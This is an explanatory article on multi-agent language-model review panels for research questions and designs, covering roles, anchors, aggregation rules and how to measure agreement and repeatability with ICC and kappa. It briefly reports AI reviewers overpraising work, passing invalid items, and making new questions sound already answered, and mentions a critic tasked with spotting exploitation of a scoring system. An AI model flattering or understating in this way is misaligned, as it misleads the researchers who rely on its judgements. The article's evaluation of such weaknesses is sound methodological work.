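# Simulated review panels for research questions and designs: how to test whether their judgements are reliable

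## What a simulated review panel is and what it is asked to judge

A simulated review panel is a group of language-model agents, each given a reviewer's role. A program combines their ratings or comments into one judgement. Researchers use these panels on finished manuscripts and, increasingly, on research questions and study designs before anyone has collected data. A design is easy to change at that stage, and a panel responds in minutes.

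Suppose a researcher at an adult-education college wants to know whether weekly text-message reminders raise attendance at evening classes. The one-page design offers reminders to 200 students and compares one term's attendance between those who sign up and those who decline. The researcher gives the page to four agents and asks each for a rating from 1 to 10. The theorist gives it 7 and comments that the hypothesis fits what psychologists know about forgetting. The methodologist gives it 4 because students who sign up are probably already keener, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the reminders from that of keenness. The editor gives it 7 because colleges would use the answer. The devil's advocate gives it 5 and objects that students can attend class without learning. A last step averages the ratings to 5.75 and returns a verdict of "revise", with a recommendation to assign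 the reminders at random.

This is sensible advice, but it is also standard textbook advice for almost any study that relies on volunteers. We can't tell from a single pass whether the panel reached it by considering this particular design. The 5.75 is even harder to interpret.

### One model in four roles

A language model is a program, trained on a very large body of text, that continues the text a user gives it one small piece at a time. It usually picks each piece partly by chance, so the same prompt can produce a different answer, and a different score, on a second run. *MARG* (D'Arcy, Hope and colleagues, 2024) defines an agent as one instance of a chat model with its own message history and its own prompt. Many current agents also have tools such as web search. The role prompt tells an agent who to be and what to look for, for example "you are a methodologist; find threats to the comparison".

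All four reviewers in the example can therefore be the same model. Its training text includes theoretical essays, statistical critiques, editors' letters and hostile referee reports. The role prompt steers the output towards one of these but adds no training in methods. D'Arcy and colleagues say that their "expert" agents have a different prompt from the other agents but no more information. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving Roles of LLMs in Scientific Innovation*, likewise treat a role as part of the task set-up, since one model can fill several roles. Taechoyotin and Acuna, in *Use of an AI Peer Review Panel to Assess Manuscript Clarity*, built a working panel this way, with leader, experiment, impact and clarity agents all running on Claude Sonnet 3.5.

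A role prompt can direct a model's attention to a particular task. In early trials of MARG, a coordinating agent that held all the instructions tended to ignore some of them, and results improved once a separate agent took over the subtask. The agent for experiments first listed the experiments that the paper's claims would require, then compared that list with the experiments in the paper. Without this step, the model could criticise a bad experiment but had difficulty identifying a missing one. The step is useful in design review, where the main problem is often a missing comparison. But role prompts can't give any of the four agents information that the model lacks, such as how colleges record attendance.

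### Questions, designs and papers

A research question states what someone wants to find out. A research design adds a plan that specifies the hypothesis, sample, measures, comparison and analysis. A finished paper adds results and an interpretation of them.

A reviewer who sees only a research question can judge whether the answer is already known, whether anyone could find it, and whether it would matter. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (Fujimura, 2026) describes a system in which an AI agent chooses its own questions, and its checks illustrate what can go wrong at this stage. The system checks whether the main result simply follows from definitions or from how the data arise, and whether someone has already applied the method to the same problem. It also checks whether there is public evidence to test the answer against, and which decision would change, and in which direction,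 for each possible result. A reviewer can't yet judge sample size or controls, because a question alone doesn't specify them.

The panel also receives the question without the related literature, and a model's written answer may not reflect what it can judge. *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (Zyskind, 2026) tested models on 40 open questions from newly accepted papers. GPT-6 Astra correctly judged 98% of them to be unstudied, but it said so plainly in only 8% of its ordinary answers, which made new questions sound partly answered. A panel's written comments may therefore understate how new a question is.

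A design gives reviewers much more to assess. The closest equivalent in ordinary publishing is the registered report, which goes through two stages. According to *Towards an OSF-based Registered Report Template for Software Engineering Controlled Experiments* (2026), authors submit their questions, theory, detailed methods and analysis plan in Stage 1, with preliminary data where the format requires them. Stage 2 covers what happened when they carried out the plan. The rubric in *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026) lists points that experts can settle before the study is run: whether the dataset contains the necessary variables, whether the design suits the structure of the data, and whether the sample is large and varied enough. A study that compares the change in a treated group with the change in an untreated one fails that rubric if it has no valid untreated group. But reviewers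 of the reminder study cannot know in advance how many students will drop out or whether reminders work.

Even a paper omits some details of how the research was done. Fujimura cites a study by Luo and colleagues in which data leakage, misused metrics and after-the-fact selection of results could be detected far better from workflow logs and code than from the final paper.

Most evidence about AI reviewers comes from finished papers, largely because conferences publish papers, scores and decisions, while applicants keep their proposals private. *Evaluating LLM-Based Grant Proposal Review via Structured Perturbations* (2026) gives this secrecy as a central reason why tests on grant applications are scarce. Some findings from papers probably apply to designs too, because variation from run to run, generous scoring and several agents raising the same point don't depend on a results section.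 Findings about accuracy may not apply, because a reviewer can build up a good record on papers by spotting weak results or claims that the results don't support, and a design has no results.

Fujimura's system reviews a study both before and after it is carried out. First, a critic sees only candidate questions, method outlines and the closest prior work. Later, a reviewer from another model family re-runs the finished study. In all five reported runs, the critic's comments changed what the study compared and how it measured it, while the reviewer found problems of interpretation. Skill at reviewing finished studies is weak evidence of skill at judging questions and designs. A rating of a design is also partly a forecast of how the study will turn out, and such forecasts can be wrong. In research that Fujimura summarises, human judges found language models' ideas more novel than experts'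 ideas, but the advantage disappeared once people carried out the ideas.

### From single reviews to panels

Results from before 2025 come from models that are now several generations old, so the scores are weak evidence about current models, though later studies still use the methods.

In *Can large language models provide useful feedback on research papers?*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 one prompt and one pass over each paper, without a panel. They tested it on 3,096 papers from *Nature*-family journals and 1,709 submissions to ICLR, a machine-learning conference. On the journal papers, 30.85% of GPT-4's comments matched a comment from a given human reviewer, compared with 28.58% between two human reviewers. On the conference papers, GPT-4 was about eleven times less likely than humans to comment on novelty, and it often struggled to criticise method design in depth. Feedback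 on novelty and method design is among the things a researcher with an untested design would most want.

MARG replaced the single pass with groups of agents in January 2024. In each group, a leader questioned one expert and a set of workers who each held part of the paper. Separate groups covered experiments, clarity and impact. Nine researchers rated the comments. The specialised version produced 3.7 good comments per paper, compared with 1.7 for a single agent with a plain prompt and 0.3 for the method of Liang and colleagues. D'Arcy's (2023) thesis on the same project, *Large Language Models for Automatic Peer Review and Revision in Scientific Documents*, reports 4.2 instead of 3.7, so the decimals deserve little weight.

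The comparison also changes several things at once. The specialised version had more elaborate prompts and took in about 80 times as much text as the plain single agent. When D'Arcy and colleagues kept the task prompt nearly constant and left out the specialists, several agents recovered fewer of the human reviewers' comments than one agent did (8.5% against 10.6%). Other groups followed with their own designs, and *Large language models for automated scholarly paper review* (2025) treats multi-agent review as a separate line of work that includes MARG, SWIF²T and MAMORX.

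Panels then became part of systems that also do the research. *The AI Scientist* (2024) generates ideas, runs experiments and writes papers. It then grades the papers with five reviews and a further prompt in which the model acts as area chair, the person who weighs the reviews at a conference. Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, tested a later version of the reviewer on 2025 papers, which could not have been in the model's training data. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on accepted and rejected papers, was 66%, while guessing scores about 50%. Human reviewers in an earlier conference experiment also reached 66%, but they tended to make the opposite error. The automated reviewer accepted 52% of the papers that the conference had rejected, and the humans accepted 17%, a difference that matters a lot to someone deciding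 which of ten designs to fund.

By 2026 developers had applied panels to research that had not yet been carried out. The BLAZE system in *Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* (2026) has an investigator, a domain expert, a methodologist, a skeptic, a reviewer and an editor discuss a research concept before any study begins. In *pAI/MSc* (2026) three agents given competing goals debate a research plan. The panel in the opening example has similar roles to the one in *Academic Paper Reviewer v1.9.0*, a set of instructions that Cheng-I Wu maintains. Wu's panel has an editor, a methodologist, a domain expert, a reviewer from outside the field and a devil's advocate, but it is designed to review finished papers.

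### Four things "reliable" can mean

*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), an audit of language models as judges, measures reliability by accuracy, agreement, bias and correlated errors, among other things. A panel can do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

The first check is whether the panel gives similar scores when it repeats a review. If the researcher submits the reminder study again tomorrow and gets 4.5, the first verdict was partly luck. The usual measure is the intraclass correlation, which compares differences between designs with differences between repeated runs. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) checks consistency before comparing judges with humans, which is sensible because an erratic judge may not be worth the experts' time. But passing this check is weak evidence that a judge is accurate. *LLM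 Judges as Raters* (2026), a pre-registered audit of models that grade essays, found judges whose scores were precise but wrong, each in its own direction. More runs would only give a more precise estimate of the wrong score. Between 38% and 100% of the variation across repeats came from the temperature, the setting that controls how much chance enters the choice of words, so a user can get consistency largely by lowering it.

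A panel may also repeat itself because it barely responds to the design. Liang and colleagues ran an early check for this on papers. GPT-4's comments matched human comments on the same paper at a rate of 30.85%, but the rate fell to 0.43% when the human comments were on another paper from the same journal and broad field, so GPT-4's comments were specific to their papers. Scores are easier than comments to produce without close attention to the text. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026), judges blind to the quality in question still reproduced 55–67% of the labels in five public test sets. A panel that agrees with experts at that level may not be judging the design's soundness at all.

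Whether the panel is right depends on the outside standard used to judge it, and different standards can give different answers. Taechoyotin and Acuna had 11 graduate students compare reviews in 140 blind matches, and their panel's reviews scored higher than human ones. But the panel tended to overpraise, while human reviewers rarely did. An author who wants comments on a draft can tolerate overpraise, but a researcher who wants to drop the worst of ten designs can't.

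Four ratings are more useful than one only to the extent that the agents make different mistakes. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, compared criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature*-family journals. Pairs of criticisms from different AI reviewers were similar 21% of the time, compared with 3% for pairs from different humans. Those AI reviewers ran on models from three different companies. Four roles run on one model have even fewer sources of difference. A later release of Wu's panel, *Academic Paper Reviewer* (2026), accordingly separates the roles "without claiming the seats have independent error processes". Disagreement between roles doesn't prove that their errors are independent. In *ReviewerToo* (2025), the permissive and critical personas diverged strongly from the others, but that could reflect differences in strictness alone.

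### Correlation, rank correlation and kappa

Much of the evidence on these points comes as one of three numbers. Suppose a panel and a group of experts rate four designs:

| Design | Panel score | Expert score | Panel rank | Expert rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 5 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| C | 6 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| D | 9 | 8 | 4 | 4 |

Correlation (Pearson's *r*) measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line, from −1 through 0 to 1:

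$$r = \frac{\sum (x_i-\bar{x})(y_i-\bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum (x_i-\bar{x})^2 \sum (y_i-\bar{y})^2}}$$

The panel's mean is 6 and the experts' mean is 5. The deviations from those means are −2, −1, 0, 3 for the panel and −2, 0, −1, 3 for the experts, so *r* = 13/√(14 × 14) = 0.93. The panel's average is one point higher, but this does not affect *r*, because adding a constant to every panel score leaves *r* unchanged. The result also depends heavily on design D, and *r* falls to 0.50 without it.

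Rank correlation (Spearman's ρ) uses only the order. With no ties, and with *d* for the difference between a design's two ranks,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 2}{4 \times 15} = 0.80$$

The rank correlation is more useful for someone who has to choose among designs. Ratings on a ten-point scale often tie, so one gives tied designs their average rank and then applies Pearson's formula to the ranks.

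Real values are lower. In *The AI Scientist*, two human reviewers of the same conference paper correlated at 0.14, and the model correlated with the reviewers' average at 0.18. Correlations have been higher for research that has not yet been carried out. Two experts who scored 50 research proposals for *IdeaScientist* (2026) correlated at 0.56, and the three best model judges reached 0.51–0.59 with the experts' average. A third expert of the same quality should reach about 0.63 with that average, because it is less noisy than either expert's scores alone. *InsightPro* (2026) reports 0.57 among three experts on 72 ideas and 0.59 between GPT-6 Astra and the experts, and agreement was lowest on soundness. AI systems wrote the proposals and ideas in both studies, so neither shows how models rate a human researcher's design.

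For verdicts such as "pass" and "reject", the simplest measure is the percentage of cases on which two reviewers agree. Cohen's kappa corrects it for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Suppose the panel and an expert review the same ten designs, and each rejects two, but only one design is rejected by both. They agree on eight designs, so $p_o$ = 0.80. By chance they would both pass a design 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the time and both reject it 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time, so $p_e$ = 0.68 and κ = 0.12/0.32 = 0.38. If each had passed five and rejected five, κ would be 0.60 for the same 80% agreement.

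Kappa can be very low even when raters usually agree, if most of their verdicts are the same. Kim and colleagues had pairs of scientists judge whether 568 criticisms by human reviewers were correct. The pairs agreed on 84.7% of them, yet kappa was 0.12, because the scientists accepted most criticisms and chance alone would have produced agreement of about 83%. Gwet's AC1, a chance-corrected measure that is less sensitive to this imbalance, was 0.81 on the same judgements. Kappa is therefore hard to interpret without the raw agreement and the share of each verdict.

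## Setting up the panel: roles, evidence, scores and the combined verdict

Every reliability or agreement figure describes one particular panel. The same model can give different scores after a change to the text it reads, the role prompts, the rating scale or the rule for combining the ratings. A researcher therefore has to settle and record these choices before testing the panel.

### What the agents read

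The smallest possible input is the question alone, such as whether weekly text reminders raise attendance at evening classes. To criticise the methods, the agents then have to imagine a study, and each may imagine a different one. A structured design removes this guesswork. *Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence*, the paper on the BLAZE system, describes research plans with separate fields for the question, a hypothesis that evidence could refute, the method, the data, the baselines, the measures and the risks. A similar form for the reminder study would need a line on how students come to receive reminders, because that is the study's main weakness.

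Even a full design leaves some things open. *SoundnessBench* (2026), a test of whether models can tell good research ideas from bad ones, notes that some strengths and weaknesses appear only after someone runs the experiments. The agents should therefore be free to answer "not stated in the design". Otherwise they have to count missing information either for or against the design.

Agents can also receive related literature. Before any discussion, BLAZE records what kind of gap an idea is supposed to fill, the evidence that the gap exists and the evidence that it doesn't. The literature agent in *pAI/MSc* starts by assuming that the central claim is already known and searches for proof that it is. It then labels the claim open, partly known, known or equivalent to a known result. Since Zyskind found that models make new questions sound partly answered, a "known" label should count only if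 the agent names the earlier study and someone can check it.

It also matters what the agents don't see. Fujimura's system has a single critic in place of a panel, and it limits both what the critic sees and what it can decide:

1. An agent running on GPT-6.1 Sol writes down the first three questions that come to mind and marks them as obvious. It then lists at least six recent technologies, looks for decisions outside computer science that each could now inform, and writes at least twelve more questions.
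2. It puts every question through six checks. Besides those described earlier, it asks whether the study really needs the new technology and whether the technology is available.
3. It looks up prior work for the best five, runs short feasibility trials for the best three, and scores every candidate from 1 to 5 on seven qualities.
4. It sends the best five to the critic, GPT-6 Astra, but withholds its scores and its favourite, so the critic can't simply echo them.
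5. It decides which criticisms to adopt and gives reasons. The critic may not choose the topic: if it proposes a ranking or a new topic, the agent may not use that as grounds for keeping or dropping a question.

In each of five runs, the critic made 21 to 26 points, and the agent fully or partly adopted 13 to 22 of them. In a study of Swiss crops, for example, the agent had planned to calibrate and check its estimates against the same classified map, which would have hidden the map's errors. After the critique, it used farmers' declarations. The critique never changed which question the agent chose. Fujimura did not compare papers with and without the critique, so nobody knows how much it improved them.

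### Roles and their checklists

The role name "methodologist" doesn't specify what to check. A more useful prompt adds a checklist and limits on what the reviewer covers, as in *Discuss More, Comment Less* (2026). For the reminder study, the methodologist's list might cover how students enter each group, whether staff record attendance in the same way for both, whether 200 students are enough to detect a worthwhile rise, and what happens to the data of students who leave. The theorist's list would cover why a reminder should change behaviour and which result would count against that explanation. Without these limits, all four agents may object to self-selection and overlook the sample size.

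BLAZE uses six roles to discuss a research idea. The investigator keeps the project on course and sets priorities. The domain expert judges whether the idea makes sense in its field, and the methodologist turns it into variables, mechanisms and rival explanations. The sceptic looks for hidden assumptions, inflated claims of novelty and confounders (outside factors that could produce the same result). The reviewer applies the usual criteria of peer review, and the editor asks whether the contribution is clear and matters more widely.

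*AutoResearchClaw* (Liu, Qiu et al., 2026) describes a smaller panel that produces hypotheses instead of a verdict. An innovator proposes risky hypotheses, a pragmatist checks them against the available hardware and time, and a contrarian looks for weaknesses and confounders. A fourth agent, the synthesiser, turns the discussion into two to four testable hypotheses and lists the baselines each one needs. After the experiments, a different panel, made up of an optimist, a sceptic and a methodologist, examines the results. Using separate panels makes sense because some questions, such as those about statistical significance, can't arise until there are results.

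The three-member council in *pAI/MSc* gives each agent a different goal. One argues for a timely question that practitioners care about, another for rigorous and new mathematics, and the third for the strongest story. In the developers' experience of building the system, a single planner settled too quickly on generic plans, and debate worked better once the agents had competing goals. They report no measured comparison between the council and a single planner. The third goal needs care in design review, because a weak study can have a good story.

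Role prompts can also vary with the study. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) describes a system that writes a new reviewer prompt for each task, for example with more emphasis on causal rigour for an epidemiology study and on novelty for a search for mechanisms. The system saves each prompt so that people can inspect it later. Tailoring helps with a single study, but a researcher who wants to compare ten designs should use one prompt for all of them, because otherwise a difference in scores may come from the prompts rather than the designs.

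Every checklist also contains assumptions about what makes research good. In *Stop Treating Metascientific Heuristics as Quality Filters in AI Review*, Hullman (2026) separates basic integrity checks, such as whether the citations are real, from contested signs of quality, such as registering the analysis in advance. Hullman wants developers to state what decision-makers are supposed to learn from each sign, and under what assumptions. The argument is about papers, but it applies at least as strongly to designs, since a researcher can rewrite a one-page plan in an afternoon to satisfy a checklist.

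### One model or several

The simplest panel runs every role on the same model. The BLAZE paper itself warns that agents that share a model and sources can reach a false consensus. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* found that the number of judges mattered less than how much their errors overlapped, so adding a fifth role that runs on the same model may help little.

Using several models can also offset their individual leanings. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, had ten models rate sentences for sentiment and toxicity and check answers to difficult exam questions. Each model tended to rate either too high or too low, in the same direction in both rating tasks. Averaging the ratings of three judges that ran on different models reduced average deviation from human ratings by 35% for toxicity and 37% for sentiment. In the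 exam task, models with similar accuracy made opposite mistakes. On one set of nearly unanimous items, some models erred only by passing wrong answers and others only by failing right ones. A research design is much harder to judge than a sentence, so these reductions may not carry over, but there is little reason to expect the leanings to disappear.

*pAI/MSc* has an optional procedure, separate from its three-member council, in which Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview each work on the task alone and then criticise one another's drafts. A fourth model combines the results. A complete run, from hypothesis to draft paper, typically costs $50–200 with this option and $10–40 without it. The developers leave testing what the option adds to future work. Reviewing a short design costs much less. Each of Fujimura's critiques of five questions cost about $2, but the critic came from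 the same company as the model that wrote the questions.

If the methodologist always runs on Claude and the theorist on Gemini, a gap between their scores could come from the role or from the model. Rotating the models among the roles from run to run separates the two effects.

### Scales and anchors

A score of 4 means little until the prompt defines it. An anchor is a description attached to a point on the scale. The methodologist in the reminder example could use these anchors for the comparison:

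| Score | Can the comparison answer the question? |
|---|---|
| 2 | There is no comparison group |
| 4 | There is one, but its members probably differ in ways that affect the outcome |
| 6 | The groups may differ, but the plan measures and adjusts for the main differences |
| 8 | The researcher assigns people to groups at random |
| 10 | Assignment is random, and the plan covers dropouts and missing records |

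The reminder study gets a 4 because students choose whether to sign up. A colleague can check that rating against the design, which is impossible when reviewers are asked only for "a score for quality from 1 to 10".

Vaugrante and Hagendorff also compared four scales: 1 to 7, −3 to 3, 0 to 1 and 0 to 100. When scores were converted to the 1-to-7 scale, judges using −3 to 3 had rated toxicity 0.31 points too high on average, probably because they treated zero as "neutral" instead of as the middle of the range. Among the other three scales, the choice made a difference of only 0.07 points. The two finer scales, 0 to 1 and 0 to 100, gave slightly smaller errors than the two seven-point scales.

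Longer prompts, which described each point on the scale and gave more examples, brought toxicity ratings closer to human ones but made almost no difference for sentiment. Much of the gain came from correcting the problem with the −3 to 3 scale, and the study did not test anchors separately from the other additions. Human raters agreed less about toxicity than about sentiment, and soundness is probably closer to toxicity in this respect, so anchors seem worth including. But they can make a panel stricter. In the exam task, wrongly passed answers made up 81% of the judges' errors with the shortest prompt and 52% with the longest. Anyone who rewrites the anchors should therefore reset the pass mark.

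Scoring several criteria separately also helps. BLAZE rates novelty, significance, falsifiability, feasibility, the strength of existing evidence, and ethical and operational risk. It assigns each criterion to the agents whose roles cover it. The methodologist and a statistician score falsifiability, for example, while the sceptic cross-checks everything. A human researcher makes the final judgement on novelty. Fujimura's agent adds up its scores for impact, novelty, non-obviousness, generality and unpredictability. It leaves feasibility out of the total, but a question that scores 2 or less on it must be narrowed and scored again.

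### Independent ratings, then discussion

Each agent should give its ratings before it reads anyone else's. A language model's output depends on all the text in its context, so if that includes the theorist's score of 7, the methodologist's score is partly a response to it. In BLAZE, each role first assesses the idea independently and supports its arguments with literature, data, methods or earlier experiments. The program should save these first ratings even if the agents later change them, as Fujimura's agent does when it re-scores after a critique. Without them, nobody can tell whether the agents agreed from the start or moved towards the first rating given.

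BLAZE then holds a discussion in rounds. The sceptic, reviewer and editor argue against the idea. For each objection, they have to identify the part of the plan they are challenging, and they should cite contrary evidence or propose an experiment that could settle the matter. The idea is then revised, and the investigator or a human decides, although ethical and other governance rules override both. If existing evidence can't settle a dispute, the methodologist and an experiment agent turn it into something measurable. In the reminder study, a dispute over whether keener students sign up could be tested by comparing the two groups' attendance in the previous term. Another round takes place only if it is likely to produce new evidence or a testable question.

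The BLAZE paper reports three completed analyses of research projects and their records, but none compares the system with and without the panel. Liu and colleagues made that comparison for AutoResearchClaw on ten machine-learning topics, counting the best of three attempts at each. Without debate, the average score of the finished papers fell from 5.62 to 4.25 out of 10. This is encouraging, but they removed the hypothesis panel and the results panel together, so we don't know how much of the drop came from worse designs. The full system can also miss serious design problems. In one automatic run, all eight methods under comparison produced identical results, so the study could not answer its question. A second run avoided this after a person told the system to check that the methods would give different outcomes.

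### The devil's advocate

A devil's advocate is told to make the best case against a design, whatever its merits. The committee described in *Debate as Reward* (2026) compares machine-generated research ideas with the abstracts of real papers. Its critic challenges another agent's analysis, looking for gaps in the logic and signs that the scoring system has been exploited, while a moderator keeps the discussion on methods.

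Several systems keep this kind of argument separate from scoring. *When AIs Judge AIs* (2025), a survey, describes one called DEBATE, in which a scorer proposes a rating, a devil's advocate attacks it, perhaps for leniency, without adding its own, and a third agent coordinates them. In *Debate, Deliberate, Decide (D3)* (2024), advocates defend competing answers, a judge scores their arguments and jurors vote. *Early-Token Confidence Predicts Reasoning Quality in Multi-Agent LLM Debate* (2026) adds a useful check from essay marking, in which another model assesses whether the advocate and the sceptic stayed in role, gave reasons and referred to specific passages. An objection that doesn't refer to a specific line of a design would probably fit many other designs too.

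The reason for this separation is that a devil's advocate's score depends on how harshly someone worded the instruction, so it doesn't estimate quality in the way the methodologist's score does. If the instruction lowers the advocate's score by *b* points, the mean of a panel of *K* agents falls by *b*/*K*. When *b* is the same for every design, the ranking stays the same, but fewer designs reach the pass mark. When *b* varies, perhaps because a detailed plan has more to attack than a vague one, the ranking changes as well.

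In the opening example, leaving out the devil's advocate's score of 5 raises the mean from 5.75 to 6.0, so if the pass mark is 6, that score alone causes the design to fail. The advocate objected that students can attend without learning, which is true but has little bearing on a study of attendance. It is better to leave the advocate's score out of the mean, give its objection to the other agents, and let them revise their scores if the objection affects their criteria. An agent told to be optimistic or innovative has the opposite bias, and its score needs the same treatment.

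### Combining the ratings

Suppose the researcher keeps the devil's advocate's objections, drops its score and adds an expert in adult education, who gives the design an 8. The four ratings are now 7, 4, 7 and 8. The pass mark is still 6, and the methodologist may block any design that it rates 4 or lower.

| Rule | Result for the reminder study | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 26/4 = 6.5, pass | High scores can hide a fatal flaw |
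| Median | 7, pass | Ignores how low the lowest score is |
| Majority vote | 3 of 4 reach 6, pass | Outvotes the only specialist |
| Veto | Methodologist gives 4, fail | One mistaken reviewer can block a sound design |
| Chair's synthesis | Depends on how the chair weighs the flaw | The chair can smooth over disagreement |
| Union of objections | No verdict, only a list | Collects false alarms too |

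The design would pass on its mean score even if the methodologist gave it 1 and the other three agents gave it 8, because the mean would be 6.25. Averaging makes sense when the agents are interchangeable and their errors are random, but here they have judged different things, and a high score for an interesting theory can't make up for a comparison that doesn't answer the question.

For the same reason, discounting unusual scores can be risky. *LLM-FACETS* (2026), a framework for evaluating language models, offers a trimmed mean, which leaves out the most extreme ratings, and reports how widely the judges differ. A lone low score may well be a mistake when all the judges have the same task, but in a panel with separate checklists it may come from the only agent that looked for the flaw. Reporting the spread is useful in both cases.

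Majority voting also works poorly when models are too agreeable. *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 14 models judged feedback on 366 faulty student programs. Most models recognised over 96% of the valid feedback but under 25% of the invalid feedback. A majority vote caught 19.2% of the invalid items, while rejecting any item that at least four models objected to caught 30.9% and still passed 95.5% of the valid ones. The models are now old, the task was different from reviewing research, and finding that four was the best threshold required human labels. About 10% of the judgements were also missing or unusable, which made the majority vote much less accurate. A panel therefore needs a rule for missing scores, such as running the agent again, so that they don't count as approval.

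An idea has to reach a minimum score on each of BLAZE's six criteria, and a high score on one can't make up for falling short on another. The repair depends on which criterion the idea fails. An unfalsifiable idea goes back for new variables or controls, and one that is too expensive gets a narrower task. The final reviewer in *pAI/MSc* can't give a manuscript more than 4 if it fails any of five basic requirements, however well it reads. Most of these requirements concern results or proofs, but the requirement to state the research question also applies to a design.

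Giving more agents a veto raises the share of sound designs that the panel wrongly blocks. If each of four agents wrongly blocks 10% of sound designs, and their errors are independent, together they block 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%. It is safer to give each agent a veto only over its own checklist, and only for requirements that a study can't do without. The reminder study can't do without a valid comparison, for example, but on Hullman's argument it could probably do without advance registration.

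A chair can weigh objections in a way no formula can, but may also reduce them to a vague compromise. *When Agents Disagree* (Maryanskyy, Budnikov and Kaliyev, 2026) compared ways of combining different models' written answers on 42 tasks. The answer a judge picked as best won 81% of comparisons with a single model's answer, while a model's blend of all the answers won only 18%. Independent judges found effects in the same direction, but much weaker. A verdict differs from a written answer, and picking the single "best" review would discard the other specialists' findings. Still, the result is a good reason to require the chair to respond to each major objection and publish the original ratings beside the decision. The synthesis rules in *pAI/MSc* similarly require the agents to state disagreements openly and resolve them.

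A researcher who wants to improve a design, and doesn't yet need to accept or reject it, can skip the verdict and keep every objection, merging duplicates. For the reminder study, the list would include self-selection and the difference between attending and learning. The researcher could fix the self-selection by assigning reminders at random, and answer the objection about learning by claiming only an effect on attendance.

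## Measuring whether the panel repeats its own scores

The reminder study's 5.75 fell just short of the pass mark of 6, so another run could reverse the verdict. To measure how stable the panel is, the researcher needs to review several designs several times each, because the panel may be consistent on clear cases but erratic on borderline ones.

### Collecting the scores

A workable test has four steps:

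1. Choose about twenty designs like those the panel will judge in practice, with a similar mix of weak and strong ones.
2. Fix everything that could affect the scores: the model version, the role prompts, the scale, the temperature, the text of each design and the rule for combining the ratings.
3. Run the whole panel once on all twenty designs, then on all twenty again, until each design has five scores. Start every run in a new session, so that the agents can't see earlier scores, and make sure the program doesn't reuse stored answers.
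4. Enter the combined scores in a table with one row per design and one column per run. Keep each role's own ratings too, from before and after any discussion.

If the agents discuss the designs, a run includes the discussion and the chair's decision. Even if the first ratings are steady, the verdicts can vary between runs, for example if the other agents defer to the methodologist in one run and to the theorist in the next. The saved ratings help the researcher find the step where the variation begins.

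The test is cheap. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) puts the cost of 23,652 reviews of full conference papers at about $1,380, or 5.8 cents each. At that price, if four roles each rated twenty designs five times, the ratings would cost about $23, excluding any discussion among the roles. The actual cost would probably be lower, because a one-page design is much shorter than a paper.

### Splitting the variance

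The scores in the table vary for three reasons. Some designs score higher than others in every run, which is the variation the researcher wants. A whole column may also be higher than the rest, perhaps because the provider changed something between runs. The remaining variation, called the residual, is chance variation in one design's score on one run.

A two-way analysis of variance, available in any statistics program, gives a mean square (*MS*) for the designs (*D*), for the runs (*R*) and for the residual (*E*). With *n* designs and *k* runs, these convert into variances:

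$$\sigma^2_D = \frac{MS_D - MS_E}{k} \qquad \sigma^2_R = \frac{MS_R - MS_E}{n} \qquad \sigma^2_E = MS_E$$

Suppose 20 designs and 5 runs give mean squares of 3.15, 2.65 and 0.65. The variance between designs is then 2.50/5 = 0.50, the variance between runs is 2.00/20 = 0.10, and the residual variance is 0.65. The intraclass correlation is the share that comes from the designs:

$$\text{ICC}(2,1) = \frac{\sigma^2_D}{\sigma^2_D + \sigma^2_R + \sigma^2_E} = \frac{0.50}{0.50 + 0.10 + 0.65} = 0.40$$

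The "2" stands for a model that treats both the designs and the runs as samples from larger sets, and the "1" means the score comes from a single run.

An ICC of 0.40 means that 60% of the variation in single-run scores is unrelated to which design the panel was reading. If the panel's long-run average for one design is a full point higher than for another, and the noise is normally distributed, a single run will still put the two in the wrong order about 19% of the time.

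If every session is independent, the variance between runs should be close to zero, because the third run of one design has nothing in common with the third run of another. A value such as 0.10 is a reason to look for a change in the model or the program. Someone who only wants to rank designs within the same run can leave this variance out, which gives 0.50/1.15 = 0.43.

The ICC also depends on how much the designs differ in quality. If the variance between them were only 0.10, the same noise would give an ICC of 0.12. A panel tested on a mixture of excellent and hopeless designs will therefore look more repeatable than it will be on ten finalists of similar quality. Small tests also give imprecise estimates. In the worked example, the 95% interval for the ICC runs from about 0.21 to 0.63.

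### Averaging several runs

Chance errors partly cancel when the researcher averages several runs. The Spearman-Brown formula predicts the reliability of an average of *k* runs:

$$R_k = \frac{k \times \text{ICC}}{1 + (k-1) \times \text{ICC}} \qquad R_5 = \frac{5 \times 0.40}{1 + 4 \times 0.40} = \frac{2.0}{2.6} = 0.77$$

| Runs averaged | Reliability | Chance of misordering two designs one point apart |
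|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 19% |
| 2 | 0.57 | 11% |
| 5 | 0.77 | 2.5% |
| 10 | 0.87 | 0.3% |

Most of the gain comes from the first few runs. Five runs is a reasonable default when the ICC is near 0.40, and more make sense when the leading designs are less than a point apart.

The formula works the same way for human reviewers. Huang and Zhou (2026), in *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment*, analysed the human scores of 8,655 submissions to the ICLR conference in 2025. A single reviewer's score had a reliability of 0.327, and the mean of about four reviewers' scores had a reliability of 0.663, as the formula predicts. They also had GPT-4o-mini rate all 11,513 scored submissions three times from the abstract alone. The ICC for one rating was 0.417, so the model's repeated ratings agreed only slightly more closely than scores from different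 human reviewers.

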